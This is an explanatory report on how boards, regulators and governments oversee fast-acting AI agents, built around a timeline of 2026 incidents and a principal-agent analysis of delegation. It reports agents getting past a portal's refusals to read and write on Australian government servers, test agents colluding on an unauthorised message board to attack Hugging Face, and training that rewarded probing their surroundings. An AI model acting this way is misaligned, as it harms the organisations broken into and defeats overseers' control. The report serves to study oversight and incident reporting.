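# Overseeing fast-acting AI systems from a distance: boards, regulators and home governments

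## What makes an AI developer's governing body remote?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, using websites or making payments. The company behind it may be on a different continent from the computers it acts on, and the people with final authority over that company may not hear of the agent's actions until weeks later. In an invented example, a company in California runs an agent on its own servers for a freight firm in Rotterdam, which has told the agent to get forty containers onto earlier ships. Overnight, the agent comes across a flaw in the port operator's booking system that lets it move other firms' bookings without permission, and it moves several hundred. The freight firm's staff arrive at eight that morning, but the California company's board, which last met in September, does not meet again until December.

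The California company is the developer. It trained the model and controls the weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The freight firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use in a product or process. A developer can also deploy its own model. The developer's governing body is whoever has final authority over the developer, often a board of directors but sometimes a board committee, a trust or a controlling parent company. The home jurisdiction is the country or state where the developer has its legal seat or from which it is directed, here California and the United States. The host jurisdiction is the country where the agent acts or has effects, here the Netherlands.

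When the agent moved the other firms' bookings, it took an unauthorised autonomous action, meaning a harmful or forbidden act that no human told the AI system to take. This can happen because people give agents goals and leave the means open. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this "solution autonomy" and contrasts it with "goal autonomy", which only the human user has. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction does not specify the platform, the customers or the permitted kinds of transaction, so the agent has to fill them in. Kolt adds that human agents face the same problem, and that the law of agency has long treated their authority as open to interpretation. It is therefore not always clear whether an action is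 unauthorised. Moving strangers' bookings through a security flaw clearly is, but paying a large surcharge for an earlier ship might not be.

Some agents have no customer because they are in internal deployment, which means the developer itself uses the model in training, testing or research, before or without public release. Such an agent can still do harm outside the company if it has, or finds, a way onto the internet.

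### Legal, organisational and temporal remoteness

A governing body is legally remote when the agent acts under another country's law and regulator. In the freight case the damage is in Rotterdam, while the engineers, the servers and most of the records are in California. On paper, the host country's law can apply to foreign companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are established, and also systems whose outputs people use within the EU. Host authorities have sometimes acted on the service itself. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily prohibited the use of ChatGPT, an American company's product, because of the personal data in its outputs. Part of the difficulty for a board is that its directors may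 not know what the host country forbids or which of its regulators will contact them.

Organisational remoteness comes from the layers of staff inside the company. A chief executive, research managers, team leads and the engineer who started the job stand between the directors and a running system, and each of them passes up a summary. According to OpenAI figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. A researcher with sixteen agents is already reading summaries rather than watching the work, and the directors get a summary of that researcher's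 summary even if they work in the same building.

Temporal remoteness means that the system acts faster than people can meet or make decisions. It would remain even if the engineer, the board and the regulator were all in the same room. Reed and colleagues describe a hypothetical risk in finance, where many firms run trading agents built on similar models and overlapping data. The agents could converge on one strategy without any agreement between the firms, and the market could move before a supervisor understood why. Kolt argues more generally that monitoring may fail for agents that work at unprecedented speed and scale.

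Part of the delay is the information lag, the time between an action and a given overseer learning of it. The rest is the time the overseer then needs to decide. Better logging shortens the lag, but not the three days a board might need to convene.

### How long agents now work unaided

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines METR's "50% time horizon" as how long people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays an account by the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's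 GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

This figure is third-hand and has no error range, and the error ranges on such figures are large. The METR researcher Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours early in 2026, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found the doubling time quite robust, as it changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic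 error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size also applies to the newest figure, the true value behind the reported forty-hour week could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

The horizon expresses a task's difficulty in human hours. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by Latent Space, warns that it does not show how long the model actually runs, so a board that hears "a week" should not assume it has a week to react. The available data on running time are older. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the median turn of Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted around 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to The Decoder.

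Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes how much of this carries over to real work, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's chart and that the gap is widening. The OpenAI figures that iXBT reports do look more modest. Agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The results of METR's own newer tests also look modest for work that needs judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

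A cautious reading is that agents now fairly often complete, unaided, work that would take a person several hours, and can complete work that would take days when software can check the answer. Naam's point matters a great deal for forecasts of AI progress but less for oversight, because an agent may do damage even if it fails at its task, and the freight agent needed only one night to do damage.

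### Who can see what, and who can stop what

Seven parties have some hold on the freight agent. The entries below describe a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | What management tells it | Anything the company does, once the directors know and have decided |
| Developer's management | Staff reports and the alarms that reach it | A product, a customer's account, a training run |
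| Developer's engineers | Logs and live activity, if someone looks | A running process, within minutes, if they have the permissions |
| Deployer (freight firm) | Its own instructions and the results; little of how the model works | Its own use of the agent, including the logins it gave out |
| Affected organisation (port operator) | Traces in its own systems, perhaps with no sign that an AI left them | Access to its own systems |
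| Host regulator (Dutch) | Complaints, reports and whatever its law lets it demand | Use within its territory; servers abroad only with someone else's help |
| Home regulator (American) | What the developer discloses or must hand over | The developer's conduct, as far as home law allows |

Engineers can see the most, but they may have no authority to cut off a paying customer in the middle of the night. The board has that authority but sees almost nothing until someone alerts a director. Company law determines how much of its power the board may delegate to those engineers. The port operator may notice the harm before anyone else but not know whom to call.

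A regulator can also examine only what its remit covers. Reed and colleagues give the example of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which investigated illegal AI-generated images on X. Ofcom could examine whether X had dealt with the risk of users encountering such images there, but it had no power to investigate the standalone AI service, Grok, for making them.

Outside evaluators are missing from the table because they cannot stop anything and because what they see depends on the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from the published report as proprietary. The company has also said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. That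 is more access than most regulators have, but it rests on company policy, so the company could withdraw it.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Everything in the right-hand column of the table changes if the weights leave the developer's control. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. The agent's software sends a description of the situation to those servers, receives an action, carries it out, and sends back the result to get the next action. Because the agent needs a new reply for each step, an engineer in California can halt an agent in Rotterdam by revoking the customer's access key or taking the model offline.

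The halt does not put the containers back, and any program the agent has already installed on another machine keeps running without the model. A wide halt can also cut off thousands of customers who use the same hosted model. Reed and colleagues list the dependence of critical functions on a few cloud and model providers as a single point of failure, one of the new systemic risks. This concentration makes a remote halt possible but also disruptive, so a manager who must choose between stopping one suspicious agent and keeping every customer's service running will hesitate.

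Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy them and run the model with no connection to the developer. The developer receives no logs from those copies and cannot revoke access to them. It can take down the download page, publish a safer version or change the licence for later users, but none of this affects copies already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy can also retrain it and remove the safeguards. Only the person running the copy, the company that rents out the computer, or an authority that can reach one of them can then stop the agent. The developer's board is remote from such an agent in a stronger sense, because even an immediate and unanimous board decision could not stop it. The same is true if the weights are stolen.

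### How the supply chain splits knowledge from control

Even where a halt would work, someone has to know that it is needed. Reed and colleagues trace the problem to the chain of organisations between a model's training and its effects. They split the deployer's role between a "deployer", who adapts the model for a particular purpose, and a "user", who puts the adapted product to work. (The AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the user the "deployer", which causes confusion.) The "recipient", at the far end of the chain, experiences the AI's action without having had any part in it.

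Suppose a Dutch software house had turned the California model into a booking tool and sold it to the freight firm. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but not that anyone will connect it to a port. The software house knows shipping and chose the connections, but is probably smaller and less able to test the model. The freight firm knows what it wants from the tool but not how the model tends to fail. The port operator, as recipient, knows nothing until its bookings move. Earlier legal scholarship holds that an organisation can only coherently answer for a risk if it has knowledge and control at the same time. Reed and colleagues adopt this idea and argue that nobody in the chain has both.

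Reed and colleagues doubt that contracts can fix this by having each buyer demand the facts from its supplier. Suppliers withhold information for commercial reasons, and a supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when two components interact, such as a persistent agent and a flawed booking system. The buyer also has to know what to ask for. Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar view of the AI Act, and argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between the roles.

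The argument is weaker for hosted models, where the developer keeps the logs and can shut the model off. What it lacks is mainly context. Several hundred changed bookings may look like an ordinary night's work to someone who does not know whose bookings they are. In internal deployment, one company is the developer, deployer and user, so it can hardly blame a supplier. The split is then between its engineers and its board, and the recipient is still outside the company.

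The law can make this ignorance worse. A firm that monitors its agents closely produces evidence that it knew of a problem and therefore had a duty to step in, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues expect regulated firms to prefer not to know when knowledge tends to come too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility. The plea can fail, as it did for the Dutch tax authority after its automated scoring system singled out benefit applicants from certain minorities. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. By then the system had marked thousands of people as suspected of fraud.

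## Who knew what, and when, in the agent incidents of 2026?

In the freight example, the port operator had a fair chance of noticing the harm first. But in the best-documented real incident of 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the agency that runs the portal didn't notice. The agency found out nearly twelve weeks later, when OpenAI emailed it.

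The steps after that email have dates and often times of day. A senator asked for the correspondence, and in November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published by the Australian Computer Society, puts the steps in order. The records of four other incidents from the same year contain far fewer dates.

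### The Medicare portal, June to September

In June, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation in which an agent had to look up figures on public spending on medicines. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and no customer was involved. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies.

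The site refused some of the agent's requests, but between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, the agent got past the refusals and retrieved public and non-public material. It was late morning on Thursday 18 June in California, which is why many accounts give the 18th. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but the documents given to parliament and the other accounts agree on June, so July is probably an error.

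Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. About three weeks later, other OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI began reviewing its stored logs for similar behaviour. The review covered billions of evaluation and training runs and uncovered the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident internally by Wednesday 12 August, so the company knew by then, and someone there may have known earlier. Office hours on 12 August in Sydney fall on 11 August in California, so accounts that differ by a day may both be correct.

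OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, 29 days after that internal record. OpenAI had sent it to an address the agency keeps for the public to report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability", summarised what the model had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian Australia report that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

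Staff at Services Australia first saw the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, when the cybersecurity team found it in its daily sweep of the inbox. It had arrived about 36 hours earlier. The team began to triage it before the weekend. On Monday the staff started checking whether the flaw was real, and the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives an early warning of "a potential vulnerability". On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the flaw, and the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency.

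The news then took about four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute. They all heard nine days after the email, which makes it Saturday 19 September. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian summary of BBC reporting, adds that a government minister heard after the cyber centre and before the Prime Minister.

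Even then, officials were unsure what the agent had done. KBIA reported that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said they became confident only after a technical briefing with OpenAI on Tuesday 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then made the breach public on Thursday 24 September, Australian time.

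### Which organisation caused which delay

From the agent's action to the public announcement, 97 days passed.

| Interval | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, which had the logs; Services Australia, whose systems did not detect the intrusion |
| Internal record to email (10 September) | 29 days | OpenAI |
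| Email to first reading (11 September) | 1.5 days | Services Australia; also OpenAI, which chose the mailbox |
| First reading to the cyber centre (15 September) | About 4 days | Services Australia |
| Cyber centre to the Prime Minister's office (19 September) | About 4 days | The officials at both bodies who already knew |
| Prime Minister's office to the public (24 September) | About 5 days | The Australian government |

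OpenAI had the logs or knew about the breach for the first 83 days, and the Australian government had the email for the remaining 14. The government is also partly responsible for the first 54 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that his company's response "was not good enough". At the same hearing, he agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age.

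The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already had the information and needed no new technology to pass it on. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Kwon said much the same to the inquiry. He also testified that staff chose the mailbox because they had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

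This is a believable account of how a security team works. A researcher who finds a hole in a government website reports it to that kind of address, and the agency fixes it. But here the hole mattered less than the fact that a foreign company's AI system had broken into a government server without anyone asking it to. That was a matter for ministers as well as for whoever maintained the server.

The extra checking also seems to have saved the Australians little work. Services Australia still had to confirm the flaw itself, and the government still needed a briefing from OpenAI twelve days after the email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and everyone in Canberra had responded as quickly as they did, the Prime Minister's office would have known by 21 August.

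On a smaller scale, Services Australia's staff also chose to check before telling anyone outside the agency, and for four days the cyber centre did not know that its help might be needed. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The same could apply inside a government, although a national cyber centre that received every unconfirmed tip from a public inbox would have to sort through them all.

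The last five days were different because the people at the top knew by then and were deciding what to say. In the messages given to parliament, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. They had some reason to worry, since OpenAI had publicly described six other cases of misbehaving agents only the week before, according to ITPro.

### What the chief executive knew

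Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman in California in early September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) describes a trip to discuss collaboration with AI companies on their most advanced models. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* puts the meeting about a week before the formal notice. By then, OpenAI's security team had had the incident on record for roughly three weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Albanese's statement that there was no notification of any kind before 10 September, so on his account the breach cannot have come up at the meeting.

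Altman later conceded to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV. When the committee asked Kwon why the company had not contacted ministers directly, he accepted that it should have. Neither remark shows whether Altman knew of the breach when he met Marles.

If OpenAI's chief executive did not know about the break-in at a foreign government's website, then the news had failed to reach him for three weeks, and the company's directors are unlikely to have been better informed. Better internal reporting would fix that problem. It would not help if he did know, because the information had then reached the top of the company and gone no further.

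### What the agent reached, and where the accounts differ

Both sides say that the agent saw no personal information. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. This means that it wrote to a government server as well as reading from it. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or login details, deleted data or kept a way back in.

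Most of this rests on OpenAI's own review. The claim about patients has some independent support, because the portal held aggregate statistics and no individual records. Marles said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. Albanese called the incident minor in terms of privacy but unacceptable. The government closed the portal and moved its data to a better-protected system.

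The accounts differ more on how many websites were involved. In September Albanese named three besides the Medicare portal: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Information Age reported Marles' assurance that the agent's dealings with those three appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. In October the magazine reported that OpenAI had confirmed access to data in at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. HeadTopics counts three websites in all. Some of the difference may be due to timing, as OpenAI was still searching its logs.

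Marles' assurance also fits badly with the later chronology, in which the agent tried to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare before moving on to Medicare. The attempt failed, so the agent may have left with only public information. But "entirely normal" is still a generous description, and an overseer who counted only successful intrusions would have missed the first sign of trouble that morning.

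Albanese and OpenAI also differ on the purpose of the research into medicine spending. The Prime Minister said he assumed there were commercial reasons for it. OpenAI says its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal evaluation. No public evidence supports the commercial explanation, and OpenAI's account fits the other known details better. Still, a government could understandably suspect a motive when a foreign company's software looks up how much that government spends on medicines.

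### What the Australian inquiries have found so far

When Albanese announced the breach, he also announced a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. The government wanted to know whether anyone had committed an offence, whether its own procedures suited such incidents, and why its systems had not detected the agent. The Prime Minister's department then ran a "rapid review" with the cyber security, AI and intelligence agencies and Services Australia itself.

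On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and published them. It did not publish the findings or the report, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, so the public knows very little about what the review established. No explanation of why nobody detected the agent has been published. The public learned from documents given to parliament two weeks later that word of the incident had taken nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

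Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that Australia plans to create a new regulator. Under the recommendations, the government would consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed time limits, legal protection for companies that report early, and a criminal offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct by a model. Several of the recommendations are only for departments to consider or explore an option. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

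HeadTopics states that the agent broke no law in force in June. The Australian Federal Police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not establish that no law was broken. The Guardian reports that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties over the incident, and that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the proposed laws would have covered it. In a joint statement, the Prime Minister and three ministers called the disclosure "inadequate".

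### Hugging Face, where the victim spoke first

The attack that led OpenAI to search its logs took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and data, disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI worked out that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, and from press coverage, including Fortune (2026).

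The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which investigated the case independently, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's reading, the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. An engineer looking at the right log during those three days would almost certainly have noticed so much activity, but OpenAI identified it only a week after it ended.

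There had been earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation also found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. Another sign was the Medicare intrusion, 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI's own logs had recorded the intrusion, but the company did not find it until August. An alarm in June would have given OpenAI time before the attack to ask what its other test agents might do.

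Once OpenAI knew, it went public quickly. The National (2026) reported on 23 July that the announcement had come earlier that week, so at most three days had passed. Three weeks later the company wrote up the Medicare breach, then took 29 days to tell the agency. OpenAI may have disclosed the first incident faster because that victim had already gone public, while the second had noticed nothing. The extra work of searching old logs could also explain some of the delay.

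### The German wiki, where outsiders found the trail

OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Outside researchers reconstructed what had happened, and OpenAI discussed the "wiki incident" publicly only after Reuters published the story. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* adds that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. OpenAI said in its statement that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears in training, testing or deployment.

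One authority, the European Commission, confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but it would not say when the report arrived, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). The date matters because the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for such reports. Without it, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company reported on its own initiative or because journalists had started calling.

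American lawmakers were questioning OpenAI at about the same time. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had written to the company after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. OpenAI replied on 31 August to questions Casar had sent on 10 August. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that the company had not released its logs. When OpenAI replied, its security team had had the Medicare breach on record for at least 19 days, and Services Australia would not receive its email for another ten. If the August letter included the question about similar cases, then members of the home country's legislature asked for this information and did not get it.

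### Anthropic's three organisations and Google's test

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. Harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. If the earliest of the three intrusions happened in April, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later, a delay about as long as in the Medicare case or somewhat longer.

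Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, later told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify Australian authorities of any misaligned activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) described the remark as an apparent dig at OpenAI. Orr may have meant within days of discovery, and Anthropic's own record could be consistent with that, since the date it discovered its three cases is unknown. For an affected organisation, though, the delay starts when the agent breaks in. If a developer discovers an April break-in months later and reports it within two days, it has kept its promise even though the organisation went months without knowing.

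Google's case has the least detail. The incident happened in May during a test of the company's Gemini model and was confirmed in September, three to five months later. There is no known date for when Google learned of it or when those affected were notified, if they were.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Action | Developer's awareness | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure |
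|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June US time, 19 June in Australia | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown; Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face; OpenAI's role between 20 and 23 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September, through Reuters |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
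| Gemini test (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | September |

Only the Medicare row is complete, and only the first two rows let us calculate how long the developer itself took to learn of the incident. It took up to 54 days for Medicare and nine for Hugging Face, counted from the start of the attack. No alarm at OpenAI revealed the harm in either case while it was happening.

The time from action to public disclosure varies much more. The attack on Hugging Face was public five days after it began, while the Medicare, Anthropic and Google incidents took roughly three months or longer. Hugging Face is also the only one of the five cases where the victim is known to have noticed the incident itself. The others seem to have come to light because a developer searched its records or, with the wiki, because outsiders pieced the story together. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but the difference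 is easy to explain, since an organisation under attack has strong reasons to investigate and speak up, whereas a developer searching old logs has no deadline unless someone sets one.

The discoveries also depended on one another. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went looking after the attack on Hugging Face, so Services Australia learned about its own server through a series of events that began with another victim's announcement. If Hugging Face had missed its intruders, the Medicare breach might still be unknown. Orr told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic also reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after that attack and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

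One incident suggests that the delay can shrink. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in a way they should not. He said this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. The same step took 83 days in the Medicare case. The 48-hour figure comes from the company itself, at a hearing where it had come to apologise, and covers only one incident.

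The five cases have serious gaps as evidence about AI agents in general. Information Age reported in October that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, so these five are a small and probably unusual selection. An incident at a government portal makes headlines, while one on a small firm's server may lead only to an email. The delays in the other hundred or so cases could be shorter or longer.

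The known delays may also understate the typical delay, because an incident enters the record only when someone finds it. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If the company finds an incident from that month in late 2026, it will have gone unnoticed for close to a year. On the other hand, an agent that someone stops within minutes rarely becomes a public case, which makes developers look slower than they are. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

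Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. The parliamentary documents are an independent record of what happened in Canberra after 10 September, but the evidence for June to August comes mainly from OpenAI. METR's investigation is an outside check on the Hugging Face case, but for Anthropic's three organisations, the basic account comes from Anthropic itself.

At least four of the five incidents came out of testing, and the Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of a public product. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how often customers' agents would behave the same way. The delays could be longer with customers' agents, because a developer knows less about a customer's business than about its own tests.

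## When should a distant overseer decide for itself, and when should it delegate?

A board that keeps hearing about its AI agents too late can try to get the news sooner or let someone closer to the agents decide. Economists treat this choice as part of the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another to act for it but can't watch all of the work. The other party usually knows more about the work and may want something slightly different. Clients have this problem with lawyers, and shareholders with directors. Economists call the party that does the work "the agent", but some also say "subordinate", which avoids confusion with AI agents.

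Each layer between an AI developer's board and its AI agents adds another such relationship. An engineer may care more about finishing a test on time than about who owns the server at the other end, and the AI agent may pursue its task in ways nobody above it wanted.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she seldom will if he knows much more than she does and they want roughly the same things, because her own uninformed choice would probably turn out worse. She approves his proposal instead, which gives him real authority without formal authority.

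In their model, the subordinate looks into several possible projects and learns what each would bring with probability *e*. The superior does her own checking and learns the same with probability *E*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. If neither of them learns anything, they do nothing. A superior who keeps the right to decide can expect

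*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*,

minus the cost of her checking. If she gives the right away, he picks his own favourite whenever he is informed and follows her suggestion only when he isn't. She can then expect

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*,

again minus the cost of checking. With *e* and *E* held fixed, the difference between the two is *E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B*. The right to decide therefore has value only when both of them are informed and they disagree.

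If *B* is 100, *e* is 0.8 and α is 0.6, a superior who is informed half the time gains 16 by keeping the right to decide, while one who is informed 1% of the time gains 0.32. A board that looks into one in a hundred of its company's agent runs is close to the 1% case, because it rarely knows of anything to overrule even though it could overrule any decision.

Giving the right away also encourages initiative. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to find things out, so delegation raises *e*. For the superior who is informed 1% of the time, a rise in *e* from 0.80 to 0.81 would make up for the lost right. But this benefit probably comes only from people. An engineer may stop looking for better methods if a committee keeps rejecting them, whereas an AI agent has no obvious reason to work less hard because a human might reverse its decision. On this argument, a board has some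 reason to give formal authority to its staff but little reason to give it to software.

Real authority can still pass to the software. Aghion and Tirole list overload as one cause, and find that a firm does best when its superiors have more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere, which encourages subordinates to take more initiative. A researcher with sixteen AI agents is overloaded too, but probably doesn't get the extra initiative in return. Urgency has a similar effect. When a decision will soon be out of date, the superior checks only briefly, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking. If the earlier ship leaves Rotterdam at six and the freight agent's request arrives at half past five, the manager on duty will probably approve it.

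An intermediate arrangement is "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop him later, at some loss to herself. She steps in only when she would lose more by letting him continue. Human supervision of hosted AI agents often works like this. The weakness is that the superior may ignore losses that fall on others. If halting an agent would cost the developer $50,000 in lost service, a manager who looks only at the developer's accounts will let the agent continue even while it does $200,000 of damage to a port operator, unless the law or the developer's own rules make it responsible for that damage.

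None of this is a reason to check less for break-ins. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate chooses among projects whose merits nobody knows in advance, and too much checking discourages him from investigating them. They contrast this with embezzlement and tax fraud, where both sides know beforehand which action is wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Breaking into a government server is much more like embezzlement than like choosing a poor project.

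### Delay against bias

The superior could also ask her subordinate what he knows and then decide for herself. But a subordinate who wants a somewhat larger budget will overstate the need for it, the superior will discount what he tells her, and much of the detail will be lost. Dessein (2002) shows that she does better to delegate to a better-informed subordinate, even one with a known bias, than to rely on this kind of communication, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

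Much of a distant overseer's uncertainty comes from delay. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, compares the error from delay with the error from an agent's bias. Suppose the right number of containers to book changes at random from day to day, with a variance of *s*² a day. Head office orders the number that was right *T* days ago, so its expected squared error is *s*²*T*. An agent on the spot knows today's number but always books *b* containers too many, so its squared error is *b*². Head office should delegate when *s*²*T* is greater than *b*².

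Suppose *s*² = 4, so that the right number typically moves by about two containers a day, and *b* = 3. If head office's information is three days old, its expected squared error is 12 and the agent's is 9, so head office should delegate. If the information is one day old, head office's error is 4 and the agent's is still 9, so head office should decide. The two errors are equal when the information is two and a quarter days old.

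A company that speeds up its reporting can therefore have good reason to take back decisions it had delegated to people or systems. Slower reporting can be a good reason to delegate more. The East India Company had to leave a great deal to its men in Asia while letters took months to arrive. A board that meets every 90 days would have an expected squared error of 360, so it would do better than the agent only if the agent were off by more than about 19 containers.

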